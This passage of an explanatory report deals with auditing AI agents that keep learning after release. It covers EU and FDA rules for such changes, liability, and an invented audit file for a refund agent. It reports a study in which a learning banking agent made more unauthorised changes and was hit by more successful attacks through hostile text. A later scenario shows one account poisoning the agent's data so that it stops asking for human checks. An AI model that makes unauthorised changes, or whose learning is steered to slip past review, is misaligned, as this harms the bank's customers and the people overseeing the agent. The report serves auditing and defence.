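With Agent Workflow Memory, the agent at first completed 31.9 per cent of ordinary tasks, and 19.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. The low attack rate came from inactivity, as with the gate that admitted nothing. Li and Zhu found that in 380 of 540 runs the agent had done nothing because it wrote its commands in a format that the bank's software could not execute. When they removed the formatting from the stored text and left the rest unchanged, the agent completed 75.6 per cent of ordinary tasks, and 57.5 per cent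 of attacks succeeded.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even before learning, the agent's results on the same task differed between repetitions in 10 of 135 comparisons, so SkillOpt may not have caused all ten of the tasks that went wrong after it was used. With SkillOpt, unauthorised changes and contact with hostile text rose in all three repetitions, while the overall success of attacks rose in two and fell by 7.4 points in the third. The study covers one model without defences, in one simulated bank, after a single round of learning. It therefore cannot show whether the side effects would grow over many rounds, which matters most for auditing an agent that keeps learning.

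### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, providers must show that it meets the requirements in a "conformity assessment". After a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and needs another assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose.

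Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes that result from learning do not count as a substantial modification if they were, in the words of the European Commission's *Recital 128*, "pre-determined by the provider and assessed at the moment of the conformity assessment". The provider must also describe these changes in the system's technical documentation, so it has to say in advance how the system may change. Schnurr notes that changes beyond the limits of the original risk assessment could fall outside the exception.

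These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety laws.

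In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one.

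Both arrangements work best when a provider can predict what a system will learn. This is realistic for a device that recalibrates one measurement within a stated range, but much less so for a general assistant. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved starting point to measure a change against. Providers of high-risk systems also choose how broadly to describe future changes. A broad description spares them repeated assessments but gives an auditor less to check.

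A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a program that estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and other programs use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarms. The first program's provider updates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The other programs now receive scores unlike those they were tested on and may perform worse, even though they haven't been changed. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how to distinguish routine changes from substantial ones.

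Learning after release also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a hypothetical insurance agent whose everyday use of a tool gradually teaches the tool to discriminate illegally. The insurance agent did not intend this and may have had no way to notice it. The company that built the underlying model understands such risks better, but its model did not discriminate when it was released. A court would struggle to begin deciding who should pay without a record of what the tool learned and when, though the record alone would not settle the question.

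### An example of an audit file

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund claims. The agent estimates the chance that the next claim is honest, and when this reaches 95 per cent, it pays claims without human review. Its prior is a Beta distribution, as in the marble example, so two counts describe everything it believes. The audit file records where each part of those counts came from (the numbers are made up).

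| Part of the file | Source | Honest | Dishonest | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The designers' assumption, as imaginary claims | 9 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Training history | 190 past claims | 171 | 19 | 0.900 |
| Update in March | 100 new claims | 92 | 8 | 0.907 |
| Update in April | 300 new claims | 298 | 2 | 0.950 |

With the file, an auditor in May can see that the agent stopped asking for checks because of the April update, and can look at April's claims. An auditor who looked only inside the agent would find just the totals, 570 honest and 30 dishonest, which could have come from any mixture of design and experience. Suppose 240 of April's 300 claims came from one new account, all of them small and honest, as if someone were preparing for a large dishonest one. Removing them leaves 330 honest claims in 360, a forecast of 0.917, and the agent goes back to asking for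 checks. The design, the training history and the March update are unchanged.

April's claims changed the agent's behaviour only in combination with the designers' assumption, though, so the file does not identify a single cause. If the designers had started from one imaginary claim of each kind instead of nine and one, the same experience would have produced a forecast of 0.949, and the agent would still have been asking for checks.

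The file could also include a limit that somebody approved before release, as with the pre-determined changes in EU law. If the forecast is allowed to move between 0.88 and 0.93 without a review, the March update can go ahead, but the April one needs a review first.

In a neural network, the contributions do not add up this way. To remove the 240 claims, an engineer would have to restore the copy saved at the end of March and retrain it on the other 60. Each row of the file would therefore need a saved copy of the agent, the data behind the update, and the results on a fixed set of reference cases. Ariq and Shahid's gate already records part of this in a receipt that identifies the versions and reference cases, the budget, the step it chose, and the case that changed most. Keeping the data is harder because refund claims contain personal information. If the shop has to delete a customer's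 records, nobody can repeat the update that used them.

Not every auditor could see such a file. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that a company's own teams usually have full access to a system, regulators and trusted outside auditors have some access, and independent researchers can only try inputs and look at outputs. A researcher who sent the refund agent test claims in May could discover that it was paying without checks, but not whether this behavior came from its designers, its training or one customer in April.
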